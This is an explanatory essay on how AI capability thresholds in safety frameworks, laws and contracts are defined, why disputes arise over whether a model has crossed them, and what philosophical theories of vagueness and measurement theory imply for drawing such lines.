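# Can AI capability thresholds be made precise?

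## What a capability threshold is and how its boundary can be unclear

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that someone names in advance, so that reaching it triggers an action or settles a forecast. AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards. Legislators have started to build laws around them, business partners have tied money to them, and forecasters need them to work out who was right. All of these uses assume that people can tell whether a system has reached the threshold. Often they cannot agree, and such a disagreement is called a boundary dispute.

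Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, links capability thresholds to safeguards in a published policy known as a safety framework. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons, the company maintains protections such as filters on dangerous requests and security controls. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to describe the mitigations they apply. OpenAI (2025), which develops ChatGPT, announced contract terms with Microsoft under which the two would share revenue until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outdoes people at most kinds of work. A forecaster might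 also bet that some AI system will score 90 per cent on a named mathematics exam before 2030. That threshold would be set by the resolution criteria, the written conditions for winning or losing the bet.

### If-then commitments and the laws that lean on them

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, explained the reasoning behind company thresholds in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if they are not ready. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect a dangerous capability within months can accept the same commitment as people who doubt it will ever arrive. The doubters expect to have to do little more than run tests.

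Developers could base the "if" on something other than capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the options. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. People care about risk, meaning the probability and size of the harm, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Capability is a compromise because it is more closely related to harm than computation is and easier to measure than risk. The Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

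METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies included capability thresholds: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The other three, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, described safeguards for deployment, as all twelve did, but didn't tie them to a stated level of ability. Nine policies gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's best performance. This is a weakness, because a model can easily stay below any threshold if testers make little effort to draw out its abilities.

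A developer's commitment to act when a model crosses a threshold can also be loose. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that the company's February 2026 rewrite dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. The rewrite also turned some of the more demanding security measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Such changes weaken the consequences of crossing a threshold, wherever the threshold lies.

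Lawmakers rely on company policies because bills that do so can pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American state bills with international rules up to June 2026 and found that the strictest proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024 and signed the lighter S.B. 53 a year later. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York's RAISE Act at first had different definitions and penalties from California's law, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line. Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act agree to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

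Loose wording in these frameworks can now have legal consequences. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a Californian developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. This gives companies a legal incentive to keep their wording vague. The same study scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found a median of 18 per cent and a maximum of 34. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The criteria came from industries like aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, so the low scores partly reflect how young the field is. Even so, an outsider would struggle to predict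 from these frameworks what a company will do.

### The six parts of a threshold

It is easier to see where a dispute lies when a threshold is broken into its parts. The table does this for a familiar threshold, the drink-driving limit, and for Karnofsky's worked example of an AI model that could coach a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

| Part | Drink-driving limit | AI that coaches weapons makers |
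|---|---|---|
| Concept: the thing of real concern | Unfitness to drive through alcohol | Ability to stand in for an expert adviser |
| Scale: the quantity that varies | Alcohol in the blood | How often novices succeed with the AI, against novices without it |
| Test: the way to get a value on the scale | Breath or blood sample | Laboratory trials, or questions in biology and chemistry |
| Cut-off: the exact value at which the threshold counts as met | 0.08 per cent in most US states, 0.05 in Utah | "A substantial chance" of success, which someone must turn into a number |
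| Standard of evidence: how sure the judge must be | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Proof that the model has the ability, or failure to prove that it lacks it |
| Judge: whoever decides | A court | Usually the company that built the model |

People argue about whether 0.08 is the right figure, but the police and the driver rarely disagree about which side of it a reading falls. In the weapons case every row is open to argument, and the test is the hardest part to provide. Karnofsky's ideal experiment would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the AI model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. The difference is uplift, which is how much AI help improves a person's or group's results over a stated baseline. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can set laboratory tasks that pose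 similar difficulties with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI in a chat window, find out where novices most need help, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. In 2024 the most common method was to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which is cheaper still.

Such questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably lacks the harder ability, but passing is only weak evidence that a model has it. Easy tests can therefore support a rule-out, a finding that the evidence is strong enough to say that a model has not reached a threshold, but they stop being informative once models do well on them. Karnofsky addresses this with a buffer, in which safeguards come into force when tests suggest that the capability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present.

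*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports a 2024 survey of 166 experts on 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that several stakeholders should set thresholds together, but it remained unclear which thresholds they should set and how.

### Five sources of boundary disputes

A wording is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. For example, "next Friday", spoken on a Wednesday, can mean the Friday two days away or the one a week later. Anthropic (2026) amended its policy in April after readers noticed that a threshold about doubling the rate of AI progress could refer either to AI capabilities in aggregate, which the company had meant, or to the productivity of researchers. Ambiguity is the easiest fault to repair, because the author usually knows which meaning was intended and can rewrite the sentence.

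The rewrite does not remove vagueness. A vague term has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and no evident sharp boundary. A man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not, yet no single hair seems to make the difference, which is the basis of the sorites argument. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports the criticism that observers could reasonably disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" to a weapons maker in OpenAI's 2023 framework. Asking the framework's writers does not help if they never had an exact amount in mind. Someone has to stipulate a cut-off, or the parties have to agree on how to treat borderline cases.

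Other disputes arise even when the wording is precise, because the measure doesn't match the concept. A school can raise its exam results by drilling pupils in old papers without improving their understanding of the subject. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once equated AGI with systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. But a narrow, popular product might earn that much, while a system with human breadth might not. The two companies turned to the expert panel in 2025. In April 2026 they dropped the trigger, and OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft. The alternative to dropping a threshold is to find a better proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real concern, and to check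 that the two move together.

Measurement error is a different fault, in which a test measures the right quantity but gets the wrong value. A bathroom scale on a thick carpet, for example, can read several kilos too low. In a 2024 review of its own testing, Anthropic found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such omissions can make a model look weaker than it is, though the company judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised similar tasks. More careful testing helps with both kinds of error, but a new definition doesn't.

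Finally, one party may hold evidence that the other cannot see. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its published risk reports. They also cite the company's admission that its older policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Disclosure or an outside reviewer with full access helps in such cases.

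Real disputes mix these sources, and the label people give them can mislead. Explaining its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not a strong argument that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end. The problem was mostly a shortage of good tests. Hardly any of it was ambiguity in the sense of wording with two meanings, so an editor could not have fixed it.

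Better tests would not settle every dispute about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a flawless trial found that novices succeeded 12 per cent of the time with an AI model and 8 per cent without it. Two honest people who had read the data could still disagree about whether the model had helped "significantly". Their disagreement would come from the vagueness of that word, which no further experiment could resolve.

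### What it would mean to make a threshold precise

People who call a threshold "inherently vague" may mean one of three things. They may mean that no sharp definition is possible, which is false if taken literally, because anyone can stipulate a definition, such as the $100 billion figure. They may mean that every sharp definition is arbitrary, which is often true and often harmless. A voting age of 18 works well enough, though nobody thinks people gain political judgement on their eighteenth birthday. The serious claim is that every sharp definition fails to track the ability that matters, so that a system could reach any chosen number without that ability, or have the ability and fall short of the number. Stipulating a definition doesn't answer this claim, which may hold for one threshold and fail for another, so it has to be checked for each one.

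"Precise" also has several meanings, and a threshold can be precise in one sense but not the others. It can be sharply worded, as the profit figure was. It can be reliably measured, as the computation used to train a model more or less can be, though that may not show how dangerous the model is. Or it can be agreed, as when both sides accept an expert panel's verdict even though no one has written down a sharp criterion.

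The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends tying thresholds to specific, testable observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. This standard treats disagreement caused by hidden evidence as a separate problem of access. The document also acknowledges that no set of predefined tests is likely to catch every identified risk reliably, and it predicts gaps between a threshold's purpose and its operationalization, which is its definition in terms of something that can be observed or measured. Agreement alone is not enough, because observers can agree on a measurement that is irrelevant to the threshold's purpose. Any capability threshold should therefore be judged both on whether observers with the same information would put a given system on the same side of it and on whether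 it still tracks the ability it was meant to capture.

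## What theories of vagueness say about drawing a line

Historians usually credit the Greek philosopher Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC, with the puzzle of the heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and a single extra grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one, so a million grains are not a heap either. The same reasoning works for AI. Imagine a developer with a model, number 0, that is plainly not generally intelligent. The developer builds 1,000 successors, each very slightly more capable than the last, and model 1,000 plainly is generally intelligent. Now consider this argument:

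- Model 0 is not generally intelligent.
- For every number n, if model n is not generally intelligent, then neither is model n + 1.
- Therefore model 1,000 is not generally intelligent.

The first line is true, the last is false, and the logic looks valid, so the second line must be false. But denying it seems to commit us to some pair of neighbouring models, say 611 and 612, where a trivial improvement makes a model generally intelligent. The argument also works in reverse. If model 1,000 is generally intelligent and one tiny loss of ability never changes that, then model 0 is generally intelligent too. Beall writes in *Vague Intensions* that vague words are useful because they mark real distinctions, which requires cut-offs, but that their tolerance of small differences rules cut-offs out.

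A few philosophers, including Frege and Russell, replied that logic does not apply to vague language. Peter Unger once accepted that words like "heap" apply to nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the most common response is to find fault with a premise, and the main theories differ over what the fault is. *Shifting Sands* (Graff 2000) separates three questions for these theories: whether a sharp line exists, why no one can find the step where the second premise fails if it does fail, and why that premise seemed so obviously true.

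### Epistemicism: a sharp line that nobody can know

Timothy Williamson defends epistemicism, the view that vagueness is our ignorance of where a line falls. On this view the line exists, so in a series of increasingly capable models, there is a last one that is not generally intelligent, and the next one is generally intelligent.

The explanation of the ignorance starts from the idea that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong, which Williamson's *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* puts in terms of "safety from error". Suppose the line falls between models 611 and 612, and someone correctly judges that model 612 is generally intelligent. The meaning of "generally intelligent" depends on how millions of people use the phrase, and if they had used it a little differently, the line might have fallen at 620. The speaker would have noticed nothing and made the same judgement,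 which would then have been false. The speaker was therefore right by luck and did not know that model 612 is generally intelligent.

This gives a margin-for-error principle that if anyone knows model n is generally intelligent, then model n − 1 must be generally intelligent too. Model 611 is not generally intelligent, so nobody can know that model 612 is. People can know that a model is generally intelligent only if it is some way above the line, so they never find where the line is.

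It is hard to see how imprecise usage could fix so exact a line. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, holds that epistemicists must both justify believing that the cut-offs exist and explain why we cannot even conceive of locating them. The margin-for-error principle helps only with the second. Williamson replies that meaning does depend on use, but that no theorist of any school can calculate a word's meaning from the facts about its use, so it is unfair to demand this of epistemicists alone. He adds that where usage is evenly balanced, the statement is false by default, because nothing has made it true.

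Others attack the epistemicist account of ignorance. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that margin-for-error principles do not govern every case of inexact knowledge. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, observes that even someone who knew all the relevant facts would not want to answer yes or no when asked whether a glass two-thirds full is "pretty full". The same seems true of a researcher who has every test result for model 500 and still hesitates to classify it. An epistemicist can insist that the researcher lacks one fact, about what the words mean, but that fact is odd if no conceivable evidence bears on it.

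If Williamson is right, a policy-maker who stipulates a line at model 500 has almost certainly missed the real boundary of "generally intelligent", and no expert panel could work out by how much. But the policy-maker has also created a new term, "generally intelligent for the purposes of this rule", whose boundary everyone can know because the policy-maker chose it.

### Supervaluationism: true however the line is drawn

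Kit Fine's rival account, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), treats vagueness as incomplete meaning. Our use of "generally intelligent" settles the clear cases and leaves the rest open, so there are many admissible ways to make the phrase precise, called precisifications. On this account, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

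Suppose the admissible precisifications put the first generally intelligent model anywhere from 401 to 600. "Model 300 is generally intelligent" is false, and "model 700 is generally intelligent" is true. "Model 500 is generally intelligent" is neither, since some precisifications count model 500 as generally intelligent and others do not. But "if model 499 is generally intelligent, so is model 500" is true, because no admissible precisification counts the weaker model as generally intelligent and excludes the stronger one. Fine calls such links between borderline statements penumbral connections, and they are a large part of the case for the theory.

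Supervaluationists hold that the second premise of the sorites is false, because every precisification contains some pair of neighbours where it fails, although the pair differs from one precisification to the next. Critics object that this brings back the sharp line the theory was supposed to remove, since it is now true that some model is the first generally intelligent one, even though this is not true of any particular model. Supervaluationists answer that there would be a sharp boundary only if it were true of a particular model that it is the first. Fine compares vagueness to ambiguity. "John went to the bank" may be true of the river bank and false of the money bank, so the sentence has no settled truth value, but "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on either reading.

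The comparison makes the logic less strange, but it does not explain why the second premise was so tempting. Fine suggests that people miss its falsity because the step that fails depends on where the line is drawn. Graff points out that this may explain why people don't notice the premise is false, but not why they believe it.

This theory leaves the most room for stipulation. A policy-maker who picks model 500 closes a gap that usage left open, which for Fine is "an extension, not change, in the meaning". A line at model 200 would change the meaning, because it would count plainly unintelligent systems as intelligent. The theory also suggests a cautious way to write a contract or a bet without choosing a line, which is to pay out only when the claim holds on every reasonable way of drawing one. The parties may then have to wait through 200 models for a verdict.

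### Degree theories: a little less true at every step

Baldness comes in degrees, and degree theorists think that truth does as well. They give each statement a value from 0, completely false, to 1, completely true. In a standard version the values follow rules that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz devised. The rule for a conditional is:

degree of "if A then B" = the smaller of 1 and (1 − degree of A + degree of B)

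A conditional is therefore completely true unless its second part is less true than its first, and then it loses exactly the difference.

Let "model n is not generally intelligent" be true to degree 1 − n/1,000. The statement is then completely true of model 0, half true of model 500 and completely false of model 1,000. Its degree of truth falls by 0.001 from each model to the next, so every conditional in the argument is true to degree 0.999. The first step therefore guarantees its conclusion only to degree 1 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.999. That guarantee falls to 0.998 at the second step, 0.5 at the five-hundredth and 0 at the thousandth. The loss at each step is too small to notice, but over 1,000 steps the losses add up to the full difference between truth and falsehood. On this account, people accept the second premise because every instance of it is nearly true.

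Degree theories have difficulty with compound statements. In the usual scheme, "A and B" is as true as the less true of its two parts. The claim that model 499 is generally intelligent and model 500 is not has parts with degrees 0.499 and 0.5, so the whole is about half true. But the claim is absurd, since model 500 is the more capable of the two. Fine's objection from penumbral connection is that the degrees of the parts do not determine the degree of the whole. Dorothy Edgington responds by dropping the simple rules and letting degrees combine much as probabilities do, so that the absurd claim can have degree 0.

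A theory that assigns degrees of truth must still explain where the numbers come from. It also has many sharp lines in place of the one it could not find, including a line between the AI models for which a statement is completely true and those for which it is just short of completely true. As Mark Sainsbury puts it, "You do not improve a bad idea by iterating it." Defenders can treat the numbers as a useful but inexact model, as a many-sided polygon is a useful model of a circle.

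Degrees of truth suggest that safeguards could grow with capability, so that less depends on any one threshold. They don't settle where a policy-maker should act, because a rule that applies "when the degree of truth reaches 0.5" still draws a stipulated line, on a scale of truth instead of capability.

### Contextualism: a line that moves when people look for it

The remaining family of theories starts from how people apply vague words. Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, analyses "John is tall" as "John has significantly more height than is typical", where what is significant depends on our interests. If I spill a few grains while making coffee, the amounts before and after differ, but they are the same for present purposes because telling them apart would take more effort than it is worth. Two neighbouring models also count as the same when someone actively compares them, so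 the line must fall elsewhere, between models that nobody is comparing at the time. Each instance of the second premise is therefore true while we consider it, which is why we believe the premise and never find a counterexample.

Graff's example of a schoolteacher shows how a line can nonetheless exist. The teacher splits a class into two basketball teams by height, although the heights form a smooth curve. Once the teams are set, the teacher can truly say that the tall children are in the A team. That statement would have been just as true if the split had come one child further along.

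Diana Raffman studied what happens when a person goes through such a series one item at a time. At some point the person switches category and also reclassifies the last few items. Someone who calls model 520 generally intelligent will now say the same of models 519 and 518, having denied it a moment before. Raffman and two psychologists confirmed this pattern in an experiment. Raffman's later theory no longer relies on changes of context, and holds that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even in one fixed context. Stewart Shapiro also gives speakers discretion over borderline cases. If a speaker calls model 500 generally intelligent and the audience accepts it, the model is generally intelligent for that conversation.

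Jason Stanley gave a version of the argument meant to keep the context fixed. A speaker points along the row of models and says, "If that one is generally intelligent then that one is too, and if that one is, then that one is", and so on. The word "too" seems to keep the standard the same throughout the sentence, yet the argument is as tempting as before. Raffman replies that standards can shift even there, as in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea". This is only partly convincing, because elephants and fleas are different kinds of animal with different typical sizes, whereas the models in the row are all of one kind. A second objection is that the sorites concerns the models themselves, and would be a puzzle even if nobody went through the series.

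Contextualism does, though, describe how people behave in boundary disputes well. Each party can interpret words such as "significant" and "meaningful" in light of its own interests, and a developer with a launch date has different interests from a regulator. Stipulation sets one standard for both. In Raffman's terms, it turns an arbitrary stopping place into a boundary with legislative force, so that a person who stops elsewhere is now in the wrong. Graff's account also predicts that the fixed line will look unfair when someone compares model 500 with model 499. A developer whose model lands just above the line has a strong incentive to make that comparison.

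### Higher-order vagueness and the grey zone

The four theories give different accounts of vagueness, but on all of them, more tests on model 500 would not reveal a boundary that competent speakers had overlooked. An obvious compromise is to replace the single line with three groups: models that are clearly generally intelligent, those that clearly are not, and a grey zone between them.

The edges of the grey zone are also vague. Twilight separates day from night, but nobody can say at which second twilight begins. Some moments are borderline cases of being borderline, which is called higher-order vagueness. This is a problem for several of the theories. Supervaluationists, for example, rely on "admissible" precisifications, but it is vague which ones are admissible. The range from 401 to 600 in the example above was a stipulation.

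Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is imaginary. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, is the best-known sceptic, and Raffman notes that ordinary speakers do not talk about borderline borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, defenders reply that people avoid repeating "borderline", as they avoid repeating "million", because the result is confusing, not because it is meaningless.

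Higher-order vagueness does not prevent anyone from stipulating a line. Fine points out that "small", applied to numbers, may be vague at every level, yet one can still define a small number as one below 100. A policy-maker cannot avoid stipulation by declaring a grey zone, because a zone with consequences attached needs two lines instead of one. The zone may still be worth having, since disputes about which side of a line a model falls on matter less if the duties at each line are modest.

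### Vagueness about which abilities count

The row of 1,000 models simplified the problem by placing every model on a single scale. In the 1960s, William Alston distinguished vagueness of degree, as in how many hairs a bald man may have, from vagueness about which combination of features a word requires. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "intelligent" as an example of a word that leaves open both which qualities matter and how to add them up.

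Suppose only two abilities matter, reasoning and learning on the job, each scored out of 100. Model A scores 90 on reasoning and 40 on learning, and model B scores 60 and 70. Everyone accepts a cut-off of 65 for the weighted average.

| Rule for combining the scores | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both abilities count equally | 65, passes | 65, passes |
| Reasoning counts double | 73, passes | 63, fails |
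| Learning counts double | 57, fails | 67, passes |
| No average, but at least 50 on each | Fails | Passes |

The cut-off is exact, but it can't be used to classify a system until someone has chosen the weighting rule. There is no fact about which model is nearer to general intelligence to guide that choice, just as there may be no fact about which of two reddish patches is redder when one is brighter and the other purer in hue. For this reason, Fine doubted that degrees of truth make much sense for words like "chair" and "game". Precisifications work better here because they can differ in their weights as well as their cut-offs. A system that passes on every reasonable weighting is a clear case.

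Policy-makers can stipulate a line here too, but they have to fix the list of abilities, how each is measured and how each is weighted, as well as the cut-off. The first three choices can matter more than the cut-off that people argue about. Disputes over competing definitions of AGI are largely about such choices.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

A definition may handle every existing case and still fail on the next one. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this possibility, known as open texture, in 1945. "Every description stretches, as it were, into a horizon of open possibilities", Waismann wrote. Fine similarly distinguishes actual borderline cases from possible ones. If every man had either a full head of hair or none, "bald" would have no borderline cases, but it would still be vague because it could have them.

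Gaps of this sort often appear when features that have always occurred together start to occur separately. John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. Before the swap, "same person" could have meant "same body" or "same memories", and nobody would have needed to choose. A person who can explain a legal argument can usually also remember last week's meeting, so an employer who tests the first ability learns something about the second. An AI system may have one ability without the other. Likewise, a rule about what "a model" can do may be clear until a developer runs 10,000 copies that together do something no single copy can.

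Careful drafting cannot remove open texture, because the drafter would have to list possibilities that no one has thought of. A policy-maker can only decide in advance who will rule on unforeseen cases and how the definition can change afterwards.

### Does stipulation cure vagueness?

John MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, holds that vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines. If so, it seems we can remove the vagueness by deciding where to draw them. The decision-maker's theory of vagueness also seems to matter little. Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, argues that such theories have less far-reaching consequences for legal practice than people often suppose.

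One objection is that stipulation changes the subject. Suppose a surgeon removes one head from a two-headed man, and we ask whether the surgeon has decapitated him. If we stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head", the answer is yes, but to a different question in the same words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this view of vague words generally, arguing that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it. By contrast, Fine thinks that a decision within the borderline region only completes the old meaning. For a rule-maker, the difference matters less than it may seem, because a statute that openly defines "child" as anyone under eighteen for its own purposes deceives nobody. Confusion arises when people forget the definition and treat a verdict under the rule as an answer to the original question, for instance by announcing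 that AGI has arrived because a system met a contract's definition of it.

A stipulation can also fail to be sharp. Wright discusses a definition of "pearl" that gives a sufficient condition and a weaker necessary one. Artificial pearls meet only the necessary condition, so the definition doesn't settle whether they are pearls. More often the definition is complete but contains another vague word. Graff imagines that Smith wants enough coffee grains "for his purposes", and stipulates that his purposes are only those he has typed into an electronic diary. The paradox survives, because if the entry is "make some coffee", one grain fewer still never seems to matter. Similarly, "performs 90 per cent of office tasks as well as a competent professional" contains one sharp figure and at least three vague expressions, so a more precise figure would not make the threshold sharp.

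Drafters can reasonably assume that a definition is only as precise as its vaguest word, with two qualifications. First, a vague word does no harm if no actual case is borderline, so "competent professional" is precise enough for a system that outperforms everyone in the field, or no one. Second, a definition made of precise words may still be vague, since Williamson traces the vagueness of a complex phrase to how its parts combine as well as to the parts themselves.

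Even if the drafter makes every word exact, the line may still be in the wrong place. A body mass index above 30 is a precise test for obesity, but the index uses only weight and height and doesn't distinguish fat from muscle, so a heavily muscled athlete may be wrongly classed as obese. Philosophers judge ways of making a vague term precise by how simple they are, how much established usage they preserve and how fruitful they prove. A safety threshold must also track the ability that matters. None of the four theories can show that it does, because that requires evidence about what the systems do.

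Finally, stipulating a line can stop developers from postponing safeguards, even when its exact place is arbitrary. Edgington describes the "mañana paradox", in which an unwelcome task must be done at some time but it never matters whether it is done today or tomorrow. A developer who owes costly safeguards "once models become dangerous" is in the same position with each release, because the new model is hardly different from the last one, which was released without them. A fixed line at model 500 stops the postponement, but only if nobody may reopen it on the grounds that model 500 is not special, since the same would be true of model 501.

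## Turning a capability into a number

A threshold can be set at model 500 only if the models have been put in order. Testers work out that order by giving each model a score.

In 2025 Hanna Wallach and colleagues recommended that AI evaluators follow the steps social scientists use to measure contested concepts such as democracy. Evaluators begin with a broad concept, such as "good at programming", which people understand differently. They narrow it to an explicit statement, such as "completes well-specified programming tasks without help". They then build an instrument, here a set of tasks and a rule for marking them, and use it to score a model, perhaps at 70 tasks out of 100.

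Each step in turning a capability into a number loses information. The explicit statement of the capability leaves out the skill of working out what a confused client wants. The test set may contain only jobs that a computer can mark, and the total score does not show which 30 jobs the model failed. Drafters set the threshold on the total score, although they care about the concept they started with.

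### What each kind of scale allows people to claim

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. A statement is meaningful on a scale only if it stays true after every such change.

| Scale | Permitted changes | Strongest claim it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things apart | "These two models failed in different ways" | Code numbers for types of error |
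| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | "A is better than B" | Ratings of poor, fair and good |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding any number | "The gap from A to B is twice the gap from B to C" | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | "A is twice B" | Length, or time in minutes |

A temperature of 20°C looks twice as hot as 10°C, but the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F, so "twice as hot" is not meaningful on either scale.

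A simple cut-off needs only an ordinal scale. If a rule applies to models that score at least 80, squaring every score changes the cut-off to 6,400, but the rule still applies to the same models. "Twice as capable" needs a ratio scale, and "improving twice as fast" needs at least an interval scale. A buffer, which triggers safeguards when a model gets close to the cut-off, also needs more than an ordinal scale, because a ranking does not measure how close the model is.

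Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not thereby 50 per cent better at maths than someone who gets 4. Instead of comparing the number of right answers, one could as well compare the odds of a right answer, which are 3 to 2 for the first person and 2 to 3 for the second. That would make the first person 2.25 times as good. Both figures correctly describe the test results without measuring how much better one person is at maths. Lewis concludes that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals, though the order of the scores is still evidence about which model is better.

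### Why "twice as fast" has no answer until someone picks a scale

Suppose a developer measures how long its newest model works, on average, before making a serious mistake. The results in three successive years are 10, 20 and 40 hours.

| The same results written as | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours between mistakes | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
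| Doublings since year 1 (a logarithmic scale) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 hours | 100 | 50 | 25 | 50 fewer | 25 fewer |

From the first period to the second, progress doubled in the first row, stayed constant in the second and halved in the third. The rows contain the same information, since each can be calculated from the others. Whether the model improved "twice as fast" in the second period therefore depends on which row we use.

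The purpose of the measurement sometimes determines which row to use. If every mistake costs the developer $1,000, the third row tracks the money saved, and the savings slowed down. For general ability, there is no comparable list of what each mistake costs.

The problem arises with real figures too. The research organisation METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, compares an older trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months with a newer one of 3.5 months, and calls the newer trend "twice as fast in log space". Measured in hours gained, the ratio is larger and grows over time. A one-hour horizon grows to about 3.3 hours in a year on the older trend and 10.8 on the newer one, so the gain on the newer trend is more than four times as large.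 After two years it is nearly twelve times as large.

Measuring capability in raw hours also gives results that few people would accept. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of about twelve. Lewis observes that if capability rose in step with hours, that one release would be a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5. This is a reason to prefer the logarithmic scale, but it doesn't show that equal steps on that scale are equal steps in ability.

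Another popular scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and an S-shaped logistic curve converts the difference between them into an expected score. On that curve, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent on a benchmark counts as one unit of ability, and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two. Lewis objects that the relative sizes of these gains depend on the choice of curve, and that other curves can fit the data equally well. The scale's zero and unit are also conventions, since Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150. Lewis accepts that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same, and worries more that benchmark designers fit their tests to what current models can nearly do.

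The choice of measure matters for thresholds about the pace of progress, such as Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of that pace. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the comparison uses the Epoch index. Measuring the same models' progress in hours of human work would give a different multiple.

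### Whether a capability is just what the test measures

The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a way to end arguments about whether a measurement captures the right thing. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he wrote that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are strictly two concepts, which happen to give the same results where both methods work. The psychologist Edwin Boring had similarly defined intelligence in 1923 as what intelligence tests test.

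Bridgman's view, which philosophers call operationalism, would make capability thresholds precise but leave no way to criticise the tests. If programming ability is nothing more than the score on a certain test, nobody can object that a model with 95 per cent lacks the ability, but nobody can call the test a bad one either. Replacing a single question would define a different ability. And if understanding were nothing more than an exam score, a school that raised scores by drilling its pupils in old papers would have improved their understanding. Scientists still write operational definitions, but most no longer claim that the definition is all the concept means.

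In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed another way to validate tests of qualities such as anxiety, for which no single observation is the correct answer that a test should match. Researchers would write down how the quality should relate to other things, then check. For example, scores on an anxiety test should rise before surgery, and should agree more closely with other signs of anxiety than with vocabulary. A test gains construct validity as such predictions succeed. When one fails, either the test or the theory of anxiety is wrong, and further work is needed to find out which.

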